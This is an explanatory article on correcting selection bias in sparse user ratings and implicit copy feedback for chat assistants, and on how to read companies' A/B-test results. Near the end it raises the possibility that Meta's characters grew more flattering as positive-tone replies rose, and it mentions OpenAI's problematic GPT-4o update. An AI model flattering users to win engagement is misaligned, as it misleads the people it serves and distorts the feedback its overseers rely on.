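Most users never rate a reply, and those who do are often unusually pleased or annoyed. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites feedback rates of 0.5 to 5 percent in deployed systems, and one system where the share of good replies was estimated at 34 percent from user ratings and 83 percent after correction.

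The difficulty is that very different assistants can produce identical ratings. Suppose two shops each have 1,000 conversations:

| | Satisfied customers | Share of satisfied who rate | Share of dissatisfied who rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 | 800 | 2% | 10% | 16 | 20 |
| Shop 2 | 500 | 3.2% | 4% | 16 | 20 |

Two shops' assistants can both receive 44 percent positive ratings even if one satisfies 80 percent of customers and the other 50 percent. A longer log wouldn't help engineers tell the assistants apart. It would still give them only the shares of conversations rated positive and negative, which aren't enough to work out three unknowns: the share of customers who are satisfied, how often satisfied customers leave ratings, and how often dissatisfied customers do.

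Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco first group conversations by topic and weight each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings. This corrects for some topics attracting more ratings than others, but not for dissatisfied users being more likely to leave one. They therefore also assume that about 7 percent of satisfied users leave a rating and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, and they allow both figures to vary by topic.

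They tested this on a public collection of replies that GPT-4 had scored. They counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as good, hid the scores, and simulated users who rated selectively. In the main test, 62.5 percent of replies were good. A plain average of the ratings gave an estimate of 26 percent, weighting by topic gave 38 percent, and the full method gave 55 percent. Across four strengths of bias, the full method was off by 4 to 13 percentage points and the plain average by 2.5 to 43.

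When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the method did worse than the plain average because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there. Its error was 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the plain average. Its estimates were also imprecise. The 95 percent intervals contained the true value in all 50 runs of the simulation, but they were typically about 40 points wide.

The test also favored the method. The simulation drew satisfied users' response rates from 2 to 12 percent, with an average of 7, and the method's assumption is centered on that same average. A company wouldn't know this figure for its own users. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest getting the necessary facts from the feedback system itself, but the two shops above would get the same facts from theirs. The engineers need information from outside the log. For example, they could ask a random sample of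 customers whether they were satisfied and work hard to get an answer from nearly all of them.

A developer can avoid depending on ratings by watching what users do, such as whether they copy a reply. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe why this is also misleading. A user who doesn't copy a reply may still have liked it. And people often copy a good factual answer but seldom copy anything from a casual chat. They write the probability as

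P(copy) = P(the user likes the reply) × P(the user would act on it)

which has the same form as the model of position bias in recommenders.

ImplicitRM trains one model for each factor and uses both to estimate whether users liked the replies they didn't copy. If the models estimate a 0.6 probability that a user likes a reply and a 0.3 probability that a user who likes it will copy it, the chance of a copy is 0.18. If no copy occurs, the probability that the user liked the reply is 0.6 × 0.7 / 0.82, or about 51 percent. Training therefore treats the reply as roughly half liked and half disliked, whereas a simpler method would count it as disliked.

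Wang and colleagues took three public sets of human or AI judgments and simulated which replies users would copy. On the safety set, their corrected reward model explained 79 percent of the variation in the true judgments, compared with 75 percent for the best rival method and 55 percent for treating every uncopied reply as disliked. Removing either half of the correction lowered the result to between 65 and 68 percent. Models trained with the corrected rewards also did better on three safety tests.

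They prove that the method is unbiased if its estimates of who liked what are already correct, but getting those estimates right is the hardest part. A copy rate of 0.18 fits a reply that 60 percent of users like and 30 percent would act on, but also one that 90 percent like and 20 percent would act on. The method can distinguish the two only through patterns across many replies. It also treats every copy as approval, although a user might copy a reply to complain about it. Both this method and Morandi and Viswanathan's still need to be tested on real users whose satisfaction has been measured independently.

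### How to read a company's results

An A/B test between two versions of a product measures the combined effect of all the changes between them, so it doesn't by itself isolate the effect of training on user conversations. Meta's version 9 introduced images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7 percent over a text-only version. Version 10 let characters send images unprompted, and Meta attributes a further 2.1 percent increase to this and other improvements. New features and new training data therefore both contributed to the upward trend. The researchers acknowledge that cumulative growth was "not entirely attributable to model updates".

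The narrower comparisons are more informative. Meta's test of fresh and old conversations started from one model and changed only the source of the prompts. Another test changed only the reinforcement learning method, and GRPO raised breadth by 1.5 percent over a form of preference training. Neither test included a successor trained without user data. Meta could have trained one only on its annotators' own chats and compared it with the deployed model to measure how much the user log contributed.

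Companies also choose what to publish. If a company runs 20 A/B tests of changes that do nothing, it should expect about one to look significant at the usual 5 percent level, and it may report only that one. Meta reduced this concern by giving results for all eight versions, including the failure. Cursor reported three measures for one model. OpenAI explained its GPT-4o update after the public had seen the problem. Nobody can estimate from accounts like these how often retraining on user data goes wrong.

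A week-long test can show whether people come back to a new character, but not whether they tire of it or come to depend on it. Continuous updates during a test can also cause symbiosis bias if both groups' conversations enter a shared log.

Whether a retrained model appears to have improved depends on what is measured. Meta's seventh version, trained for engaging conversation, solved 50.5 percent of problems on a mathematics test, compared with 68.0 percent for the Llama model it started from. On one programming test, the score fell from 86.0 to 66.6 percent. Users of a chat character may not care about these declines, but tests of engagement alone would not have shown them.

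Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 percent, which Meta counts as an improvement. That share would also rise if the characters had become more flattering, and the researchers don't list flattery among their main reply measures. They did track other failures, including replies that violated a character's instructions. These fell from 26.6 percent in version 2 to 5.8 percent in version 8, after annotators had marked such replies and rewritten some of them. Annotators can mark and rewrite replies with any fault they know to look for, whether or not users complain about it.
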